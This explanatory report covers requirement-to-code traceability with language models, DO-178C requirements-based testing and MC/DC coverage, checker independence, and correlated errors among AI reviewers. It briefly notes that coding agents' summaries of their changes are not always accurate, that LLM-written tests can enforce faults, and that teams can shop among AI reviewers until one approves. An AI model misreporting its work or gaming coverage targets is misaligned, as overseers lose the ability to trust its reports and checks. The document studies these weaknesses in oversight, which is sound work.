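Creating and maintaining links by hand is slow, so researchers have long tried to automate it. This is hard because true links are rare and often connect texts that share few words. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a tourism program, where six files implement a requirement describing how a tourist leaves feedback about a site. Existing methods, which first search for files with similar text and then ask a language model about each one, found two of the six.

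Modern language models can read a whole program of this size at once, so Banerjee and colleagues tried skipping the search. They used an August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on three sets of requirements and code whose correct links people had already identified. The set closest to avionics is Dronology, drone software with 57 requirements and 184 code files. Of the 10,488 possible pairs, 393 are true links.

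| Method, all with GPT-5 | True links found | True links missed | False links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search first, then a cautious instruction | 95 | 298 | 111 |
| Whole program, cautious instruction | 101 | 292 | 126 |
| Whole program, instructed to include doubtful links | 274 | 119 | 1,225 |
| Two agents debate, a third decides; doubtful links included | 198 | 195 | 554 |

The third method found the most true links, but it still missed 30% of them, and 82% of the links it proposed were false. It did better on both measures on the tourism program. On a healthcare program it found 85.7% of the true links, but only 11.6% of its proposals were correct. Averaged over all three programs, it found 80.9% of the true links, and 17.8% of its proposals were correct. The debate method was more selective, finding 71.0% of the true links, and 24.5% of its proposals were correct. Newer models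 may well improve on these figures.

Even with this many errors, the method can save work. A reviewer checking its proposals for Dronology would look at 1,499 pairs instead of 10,488. Banerjee and colleagues reasonably treat a missed link as the worse error here, because the reviewer can reject a false link but may have to search all the remaining pairs to find a missing one. If nobody reviews the proposals, false links become the greater danger. A missed link leaves an empty cell that prompts someone to investigate, but a false link can fill a cell that should be empty. With four out of five proposals false, the matrix could look complete while many requirements had no code behind them.

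Error rates also depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) tested several models on linking documentation to code, which is probably easier than linking requirements to code because documentation often names the code it describes. Nearly all of the models had high precision, meaning that most of the links they proposed were right, but they found only 47% to 75% of the true links. Some models also produced "phantom" links, to code that the documentation referred to but that was not in the set they had received. Software can easily catch these by checking that the target is in the set, but false links to files in the set are much harder to catch.

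AI-written code makes the problem more pressing. Banerjee and colleagues note that it typically comes without links to the requirements or prompts behind it. Coding agents often summarise their changes for developers, but the summaries are not always accurate. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that every recovery method, from early text matching to language models, looks for links after the code is written, and proposes building them into the structure of the code instead. An agent could then record each link as it writes the code, while the requirement is still in its context. Someone would still have to check the code against the requirement to find out whether the link is right.

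## Testing against requirements and measuring coverage

A trace link records that a routine is supposed to implement a requirement. Engineers check whether it does mostly by running the software and comparing the result with what the requirement calls for. A test case consists of inputs, the conditions under which the software runs, and an expected result. In a requirements-based test, the inputs and the expected result come from the requirement, not the code.

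### Deriving tests from a requirement alone

Under the revised requirement DLR-1 in the spoiler example, the software sets WHEELS_FAST to true when the last five wheel-speed readings all exceed 60 knots. A sensor can report thousands of different speeds, so testers can't try every sequence of five. Instead, they divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups of values that the software should treat alike. A single valid reading belongs to one of two classes, at most 60 knots or above 60 knots. If the software handles 95 knots correctly, it probably handles 96 correctly too, so a few values from each class are enough.

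*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017) explains that errors tend to occur at the edges of the classes. Testers therefore add boundary values just below, on and just above each limit, such as 59, 60 and 61 knots here. If a programmer typed "at least 60" instead of "more than 60", the code would pass at 59 and 61 and fail only at 60. The number of readings has a boundary too. Four fast readings followed by a slow one should leave WHEELS_FAST false, but a fifth fast reading in place of the slow one should make it true.

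DO-178C also requires robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs and conditions. The sensor might report minus 5 knots or 900 knots, or stop reporting. The expected result must still come from a requirement. If no requirement covers a sensor that stops reporting, the tester cannot complete the test and has found a gap in the requirements that someone must fill.

Testers who copied their expected results from the code could approve faulty code, as noted earlier. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), the standard's writers also wanted to keep testers away from the code because people who start from it cannot discover a requirement that nobody implemented.

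DO-178C's glossary mentions test cases written to exercise a particular path through the program, and some engineers took this as permission to write tests from the code. *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), a paper from the EUROCAE/RTCA Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the standard, rejects this reading for Levels A to D. Levels A to C require tests of both high-level and low-level requirements, while Level D requires tests of only the high-level ones.

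Sun and colleagues, some of whom work in the industry, estimate that writing, debugging and reviewing low-level tests takes two days per function on average. A program of 250,000 lines with 25 lines per function has 10,000 functions, so its tests would take 20,000 days of work. They add that many people in the field consider low-level testing to be of fairly little value, so companies have a strong incentive to automate it. Their tool generates the tests from requirements that engineers have rewritten as logical formulas, without using the code. Other tools start from the code, which is easier because the code is already machine-readable.

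### Measuring what the tests covered

Once the tests exist, DO-178C requires a two-step analysis. The first step checks whether every requirement has both normal and robustness tests. The second, structural coverage analysis, measures how much of the code those tests exercised.

If some code never ran, the team has to find out why. The testers may have overlooked something in the requirements, in which case they add a test. The requirements may be incomplete, in which case someone has to write the missing one before it can be tested. Or the code may be dead or deactivated, which calls for the steps described earlier. Tests written by reading the unexercised lines do not count, even though they would raise the coverage figure much faster. Coverage analysis is a way of judging tests that engineers wrote for another purpose, and Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C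 Assurance Case* that it is not a form of testing.

The software level determines how thorough the coverage must be, and the coverage requirements are defined in terms of conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no AND, OR or NOT in it, such as WEIGHT_ON_WHEELS. A decision is a whole expression built from conditions, such as ARMED AND (WEIGHT_ON_WHEELS OR WHEELS_FAST).

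| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels that need it | Fewest tests for the spoiler decision | Certain to catch OR typed as AND? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C | 1 | No |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 | No |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own | A | 4 | Yes |
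| All combinations | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 | Yes |

Test T-2 from the trace matrix achieves decision coverage, but it missed an AND typed in place of an OR in SET_DEPLOY, the routine that issues the deploy command.

Testing every combination of conditions would be the most thorough, but the number of tests doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues report that of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995, about 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 tests per second. MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests. Masking MC/DC, a looser version, lets other conditions change between two tests as long as they cannot affect the outcome. According to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU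 Compiler Collection* (2025), this lowers the minimum for N conditions from N + 1 tests to 2√N, rounded up, which is 12 tests for 36 conditions. The two versions are about equally good at finding errors.

Holloway recounts that the committee wanted tests to explore Level A logic fully but recognised that this was impractical. As a compromise, it adopted MC/DC, a method from hardware testing that engineers had already tried on three aircraft programmes. The recorded reasons for the lower levels are much less detailed. For Level C, the only rationale is that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory.

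### The spoiler decision worked through

A stands for "armed", B for "weight on wheels" and C for "wheels fast", so the requirement is A AND (B OR C). In the table, TTF means A and B are true and C is false. The last two columns show the output of two faulty versions of the code.

| Test | Expected command | Output if OR is typed as AND | Output if the brackets are misplaced: (A AND B) OR C |
|---|---|---|---|
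| TTF | Deploy | **Stay down** | Deploy |
| FTF | Stay down | Stay down | Stay down |
| TFF | Stay down | Stay down | Stay down |
| TFT | Deploy | **Stay down** | Deploy |

Each condition has a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the command changes with it:

- For A, the pair is TTF and FTF.
- For B, the pair is TTF and TFF.
- For C, the pair is TFT and TFF.

The four tests therefore achieve MC/DC. They also expose the typing error, because the spoilers stay down in TTF and TFT when they should deploy. Any test set that achieves MC/DC for this decision would catch the error, since the pair for B has to include TTF.

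The four tests do not catch the misplaced brackets, because the faulty code gives the expected result in all of them. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, use this expression and set of tests to show that MC/DC can miss grouping errors. In the spoiler example the error could be deadly. During take-off, when the system is not armed but the wheels pass 60 knots, the faulty code would raise the spoilers just as the aircraft needs lift. A tester working through HLR-2, which forbids deployment at any other time, might well think of the take-off run and add the test FTT. That test would catch the error, but it would not change the coverage figure, which is already 100%.

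Tests of this decision cannot reveal a missing requirement. Suppose the pilots touch down, decide to take off again and push the engines to full power. The spoilers should retract, but nobody wrote this into the system requirements. The code therefore has no condition for engine power, and the coverage tool has no unexercised branch to report. The spoilers would stay up even though every requirement has a test and the tests achieve MC/DC.

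### Three purposes that depend on where the tests come from

DO-178B did not state the intent of MC/DC, but Rushby identifies three plausible purposes. The obvious one is to ensure that the tests are thorough. Another is to ensure that the requirements are detailed. Tests written from vague requirements would not exercise every condition in the code, so the requirements need roughly the same branches as the code. The third is to find seemingly unreachable code, which may be reachable in circumstances that nobody anticipated.

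All three depend on deriving the tests from the requirements. A tester who derives them from the code can reach full coverage even with a one-line requirement, because the tests don't depend on it. RAISE_PANELS, the routine without a requirement in the earlier trace matrix, would get its own test and no longer stand out. The tester could even make a dead routine appear covered by calling it directly. The tests would be thorough only in running every line, because their expected results would come from the code.

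### Coverage as a check on existing tests

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, studied what MC/DC adds to requirements-based testing. Their test case was the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C code and ten operating modes, and an error could have caused the mission to fail. They first tested each mode against its specification in a simulator, which exposed many errors, including a threshold that was too high by a factor of 1,000. They then measured coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

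Most of the unexercised code handled errors, such as failed sensors and impossible clock readings. Most of the new tests found nothing wrong, but some revealed faults the first round missed. For example, if one sun sensor failed permanently, the software would discard data from all the others. A wrong magnetometer value could also crash the program.

The most instructive fault concerned the satellite's solar paddles. The software originally recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later switched to one bit per paddle, so that four deployed paddles gave the value 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. As a result, the software used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. This was close enough to the correct one that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, and functional testing alone did not reveal the error. Coverage analysis revealed it by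 showing that one branch never ran.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that a study of one program is not conclusive. They did not compare the extra tests with the same amount of time spent on more functional testing. The study therefore shows that coverage analysis can find important faults, but not that it is the most efficient way to find them.

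Some of the unexercised code implemented features missing from the specification, which illustrates Rushby's second purpose. Under DO-178C, the team would have had to write requirements for those features before testing them.

### Coverage as a target

The result is much less reassuring when people or tools choose tests in order to reach a coverage figure. One weakness is that the figure depends on how the programmer laid out the code. The spoiler decision fits on one line, but a programmer could also split it in two:

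```
ON_GROUND = WEIGHT_ON_WHEELS OR WHEELS_FAST
DEPLOY = ARMED AND ON_GROUND
```

The program behaves as before, but the tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT now achieve full MC/DC, because each line counts as a separate decision. On the one-line version, the same tests achieve only a third of the required coverage. Yet if the programmer types AND instead of OR in the first line of the new version, all four tests still pass. The two tests that would have exposed the error, FTF and FFT, have the system disarmed, so the spoilers stay down whatever the first line produces.

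Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured the size of this effect on six avionics systems for flight guidance and cockpit displays. They produced two equivalent versions of each system, one with many simple decisions and one with fewer, more complex decisions. They used a tool to generate tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on the simple version, then ran those tests on the complex version. Coverage fell by 29.5 percentage points on average, relative to the maximum possible. In the worst case, a display system consisting almost entirely of complex logic, it fell from 100% to 13.6%. That system needed 23 tests in its simple form and 463 in its complex form.

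Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, planted errors in four avionics systems to check whether tests with lower coverage also found fewer faults. On the complex versions, tests generated from the simple versions, whose decisions had been split up, found between 18% and 99% fewer faults than tests generated from the complex versions. Developers can therefore save a lot of money by splitting up decisions, but they may also do it innocently, because short lines are easier to read. The researchers recommend measuring coverage on a version with the decisions recombined, whichever version flies.

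In another experiment, reported in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared tests that a tool generated to achieve coverage with tests that used random inputs. They studied four avionics systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each system, they made 250 copies with one planted error apiece and counted how many errors each set of tests revealed in the program's outputs. They also used coverage as a filter, keeping only the tests from a random pool that added coverage. In each comparison, the purely random set was the same size as the set it was compared with.

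| System | Generated to achieve MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, filtered by MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
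| Infusion pump, main control | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, the tests generated to achieve MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. The generated tests were short, changed only a few inputs, and often ran a faulty line without the error reaching a visible output. Filtering random tests by coverage gave small gains in fault detection on the avionics systems, though the gain on the first cockpit display was not statistically significant.

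In the other three systems, much of the behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of events. Random inputs seldom produce such a sequence, so the generated tests did far better than random ones. The generated tests still missed more than half of the faults.

Tests generated for coverage also find planted errors more easily than many real ones. The infusion pump's main control software had seven real faults, yet only 1.8% of the generated tests failed on this version, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Most of the real faults were omissions. For example, the developers had not provided for someone starting and cancelling an infusion at the same moment, and covering the existing code does not require a test of that case.

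Observable MC/DC is stricter than MC/DC because it also requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests generated for it found more planted faults than random tests on all seven systems. On the first cockpit display, moving to the stricter measure raised the share of faults found from 18.6% to 90.5%. Most of that gain came from the larger number of tests, since a random set of the same size found 83.5%.

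The experiments support using coverage in the order that DO-178C prescribes. When testers have worked from the requirements, an unexercised branch is evidence that they or whoever wrote the requirements missed something. Full coverage from tests that exist only to exercise branches mainly shows that the tool that generated them worked. The same figure can come from either kind of test, so a reviewer has to know how the tests were produced. This also applies when an AI agent is told to raise the figure.

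### Tests that language models write from existing code

Under DO-178C, testers should not derive tests from code, but language models make this easy to do. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) examined what happens when tests are generated from faulty code. They took 145 past changes to three large open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests did not detect. They then gave the faulty code to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and asked for tests that covered the changed lines. The model could run each test and revise it up to six times.

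Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest either passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

The result arises partly because such tools treat the existing code as correct, so they revise or discard any test that fails on it. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests for their count, but a normal tool would have discarded the tests that revealed the faults. The test-writing model also had no independent statement of what the code should do. Lack of skill is probably not the main explanation, because the researchers used only faults for which a language model could write a revealing test when it saw the correct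 code alongside the faulty code.

Tests that enforce faults often keep doing so as the code changes. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through up to 49 later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. A developer who eventually corrects the fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

Tests can also become outdated when the intended behaviour changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which three coding agents could repair failing tests. They did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the updated behaviour, because there was no failure for them to respond to.

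Other recent results look much better for AI. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by Claude detected 75.2% of planted errors, compared with 56.6% for tests written by people. Claude's tests also covered 90.5% of lines, compared with 73.0% for the human-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker* (2026) found Claude's tests broadly comparable to two collections of human-written tests by all four methods it used, including planted errors.

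These findings are compatible with those of Charoosaei and colleagues, because a score based on planted errors treats the original code as correct and measures whether tests detect a change. Suppose the original SET_DEPLOY has AND where it should have OR, and a model writes a test that requires this behaviour. If the planted "error" happens to correct AND to OR, the test fails and is counted as having detected an error. Models can therefore be better than people at recording what a program does and still be poor at detecting that it does the wrong thing. Recording current behaviour helps catch accidental changes later, but it is not evidence that the code meets its requirements.

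A model can also work from the requirement without seeing the code, as DO-178C expects of a human tester. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this with five models on ten real bugs in a widely used Java library. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The sample is small, but the result suggests that withholding the code removes much of the bias towards the program's existing behaviour.

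A specification does not guarantee good tests, though. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models explicit specifications and even inputs known to trigger the faults, so they only had to work out the correct results. Their tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults. The study kept only the hardest faults, so the rate on ordinary ones is probably higher. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) adds that writing a correct specification still needs a human. Like any other tester, a model that derives its tests faithfully from the spoiler requirements would never check what happens when the pilots decide to take off again.

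## Who may check the work

A tester who starts from the requirement can still misread it. Suppose the programmer of CHECK_SPEED, the routine that implements DLR-1, takes "exceed 60 knots" to mean 60 knots or more. If the same person writes the test, the expected result at exactly 60 knots will contain the same mistake, and the faulty code will pass. If a colleague who reads the requirement correctly writes the test, the code will fail. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from a company that sells testing tools, DO-178C asks for independence so that one misinterpretation does not affect both the software and the check on it.

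### What DO-178C counts as independent

For independence, DO-178C requires an item's checker to be someone other than its author, so two programmers can review each other's code. They may share an employer, an office, a manager and a deadline. A tool can be the checker if its check is equivalent to a person's. For quality assurance staff, who audit whether the team follows its own plans, independence also means having the authority to get problems corrected.

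LDRA explains that where independence applies, the programmer who wrote the code must not write its low-level tests. The designer or programmer may still write the high-level tests, on the grounds that more people usually help develop high-level requirements.

What someone else must check grows with the software level.

| Level | Objectives needing independence | What someone else must check |
|---|---|---|
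| D | 2 | Whether the team followed its approved plans, and whether the finished software and its records are complete and consistent |
| C | 5 | Also the plans and standards themselves, whether the team followed the standards, and whether it met the conditions for moving from one stage to the next |
| B | 18 | Also whether requirements, source code and compiled program comply with the level above; the accuracy of requirements and algorithms; files of configuration data; statement and decision coverage; and coverage of the ways in which parts of the program affect one another |
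| A | 30 | Also the software architecture, the accuracy of the code, its response to abnormal inputs, the test procedures and results, whether the tests cover the requirements, MC/DC, and instructions that the compiler added |

At Levels C and D, only quality assurance has to be independent, so a programmer may review their own code. Level B requires a second person for the main technical comparisons, and Level A also requires a second person to check the tests. Holloway and Graydon concluded that the differences between Levels B and A all concern how much confidence the evidence justifies, and that none adds a property the software must have. The only evidence they could cite for the value of independence was an assertion in one of the standard's supporting documents.

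### Separate managers and separate money

A reviewer can be independent in DO-178C's sense and still depend on the developer for a salary. The engineering society IEEE (2005) sets out a fuller notion in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for software verification and validation, which distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test shared ones for errors that could hide errors in the software.
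- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. It can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot cut short an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

The standard then grades five common arrangements on each.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
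|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another company | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
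| Embedded | Staff of the developer who join its reviews and mainly check procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Software whose failure could kill people usually requires classical independence. If a company did only what DO-178C requires, its checking would probably count as internal or embedded, even at Level A. IEEE warns that internal checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers, and that peer pressure may make them less aggressive.

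Other industries call for more separation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorses the 2004 standard, with some exceptions, for safety-system software in nuclear plants. *SWE-141*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, requires all three kinds of independence for human spaceflight and other major projects. The checkers may not belong to any company associated with the developer or have any actual or perceived conflict of interest. However, a project that qualifies for this checking but doesn't receive central funding must pay for it or obtain a waiver, which weakens the financial separation.

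The National Academies observed in a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software that checkers further removed from daily work take longer to get information back to the developers. IEEE's integrated arrangement gives up some technical independence for faster feedback.

In civil aviation, organisational independence comes from the certification authority, which reviews the work in addition to the company's own checks. The authority has its own managers and budget, but it sees only samples of the work, while a colleague of the developer may have read every line.

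### Delegated engineers

The FAA's oversight also depends heavily on Designated Engineering Representatives, who are company staff. Rushby explains that checking every objective takes a vast amount of oversight, and that the FAA, unlike the European authorities, does not charge applicants for its services.

One argument for delegation is that an engineer who has spent years on one manufacturer's flight controls knows where such systems tend to go wrong, while a visiting official may not know which questions to ask. Another is that delegation lets the FAA put many more people on oversight than it could employ itself.

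Rushby describes the common objection to delegation as the fox guarding the henhouse. A delegated engineer who reports a serious problem late in a project may delay the aircraft, at great cost to the company that decides the engineer's pay and promotion. Even without an order from the employer, the engineer may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt in a borderline case. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later made this objection much harder to dismiss.

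The two sides are largely talking about different things. Knowledge of the system helps an engineer find a problem, while pressure from an employer affects what the engineer does about it. In IEEE's terms, a delegated engineer can have good technical independence but weak managerial and financial independence. It would therefore make sense to keep the engineer's expertise and protect the reporting of problems, for instance by giving the engineer a direct route to the authority.

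A checker at another company still faces pressure to approve the work if the developer chooses that company. Under Common Criteria, the computer security standard, vendors select the laboratory that evaluates their product. Ferreira and colleagues describe the concern that vendors will pick laboratories known for evaluations that cost less, take less time or are less thorough. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose its customers.

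### Independent people can make the same mistakes

All these arrangements separate people in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Engineers have tested this idea in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, very few inputs will make two of them fail at once. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on huge numbers of tests and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed, which would save the work of finding the correct answers.

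*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extra version that had already been through several million tests.

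Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet some inputs caused as many as eight programs to fail at once. Programs failed together so much more often than chance would explain that the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

In figures they published later, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40, counting the group as failing when at least two of its versions failed. If failures had been independent, the expected number for the group would have been about 3 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000, or 1.5. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, compared with nearly 500 if failures had been independent.

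### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics described the work as a casual process with classroom programmers and inadequate testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, individual versions failed on 27% of the inputs, although the inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The 200 tests were only an entry condition, applied after the students' own testing.

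The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. In their own experiment, the faults behind joint failures were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, and the failures had a difficult input in common. The UCLA team had not published the analysis needed to tell whether versions failed on the same inputs.

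Knight and Leveson also disagreed with one critic about what counts as a failure. The critic argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, since different wrong answers leave no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. They are right about an interceptor or flight controls that must keep working, but the critic's argument has merit for systems that can stop safely. Swedish railways, for example, used two programs to control signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

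Knight and Leveson have the stronger case about independence, mainly because others repeated their result. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. A stricter process might still make joint failures less common, but Knight and Leveson acknowledged that nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to find out. Another study, with eight versions, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

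Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that versions of the most critical software fail independently at the extremely low failure rates it needs.

### How much a second checker adds

The same reasoning applies to two people or two AI systems checking the same work for faults. Suppose that each misses a given fault with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. Their misses are independent when *r* = 0, and they always miss the same faults when *r* = 1.

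To derive the chance that both miss a fault, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus *p*². Since correlation is covariance divided by variance in this case,

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
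|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reduces undetected faults by only half as much as it would if their misses were independent. A much weaker checker can help more if its misses are independent of the first checker's. For example, if the first checker misses 10% of faults and the second independently misses 30%, only 3% of faults get past both.

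Correlation matters even more when the checkers are very reliable. At *p* = 0.0007, the average failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a correlation of only 0.02 makes joint failures about 30 times as frequent as they would be if the checkers failed independently.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose that 80% of faults are so easy that nobody misses them, and that each of two checkers independently misses each of the other faults half the time. Each checker misses 10% of all faults, and both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, which gives a correlation of about 0.44. Isolating the checkers would not reduce this correlation, because it arises from some faults being harder to find than others.

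### AI systems as checkers

Cost used to limit the use of separately written versions of a program, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Reviews have become cheap in the same way, so a company can have a dozen AI reviewers read every research result, but how much they add depends on how often they miss the same things.

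Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

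The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula. It matters when people treat agreement as a sign of correctness. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 60% of their joint errors match. They will agree on a wrong answer for 3.3% of all questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the figure would be about 0.3%.

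A model may also overrate work that resembles its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so current figures could be different.

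DO-178C defines an independent checker as a person or tool other than the author, which gives little help in deciding which AI checkers qualify. A fresh instance of the model that did the research might satisfy that wording, but its check is closer to an author rereading their own draft the next day than to a second person's review. The new instance starts without the author's reasoning or an earlier answer to stay consistent with, so it may well catch slips such as a wrong sign or a mislabelled column. But if the model's training led it to handle some part of statistics incorrectly, the new instance will probably make the same error.

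A model from another company is a better choice, since its developers made different decisions about data and training. The 2025 results suggest that such a model is still only partly independent. The companies train on much of the same public text, so an error common in the literature can reach all their models.

A conventional tool can be much more independent of the author. A proof checker, or a program that recalculates an average from the raw data, does not share a language model's patterns of reasoning. But such tools check only what someone has specified precisely. If the researchers averaged the wrong quantity, the recalculation will still produce the same number. The tool may also have faults, so how far to trust it is a separate question.

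Human reviewers have different training and can ask whether the experiment addresses the right question. But they are slow and expensive, and they lose much of their independence if they read only the AI system's summary of its work. Reviewers who start from the raw data and the original question meet IEEE's condition that checkers form their own understanding of the problem, while those who start from a persuasive write-up may not.

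Researchers can measure the correlation between two checkers by planting known faults in a set of results and counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss. If there are 1,000 faults and each checker misses 100, independent checkers would both miss about 10 of the same faults, while 55 shared misses would indicate a correlation of 0.5. The estimate depends on the quality of the planted faults, and a language model that invents them may leave out the kinds that language models overlook.

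A research team that chooses its own AI reviewer and writes the instructions can try several models, or reword the instructions, until a model approves the result. Common Criteria vendors can similarly look for a lenient laboratory, but with AI reviewers this takes minutes and may leave no trace. Managerial independence would require someone outside the team to choose the reviewer, keep its instructions and record every run, including the ones that found problems.

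### Outside audits of AI developers

Some of this separation will soon be a legal requirement for AI companies. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind. The auditors must come from outside the company, which DO-178C does not require of an aircraft maker's reviewers.

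How independent such auditors are in practice will depend on who selects them, who pays them and who decides what they may see. If a developer can replace an auditor after a critical report, the auditor faces much the same pressure as a delegated engineer. A yearly audit of a company is also a poor substitute for checking a particular finding, because the company may act on the finding months before the auditors arrive.

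Auditors will probably use language models to read the large volume of records that AI research produces. If an auditor uses the same model that did the research, or one with similar blind spots, the audit can meet every condition for managerial and financial independence and still miss the errors that the developer missed.

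## Trusting tools and replacing tests with proofs

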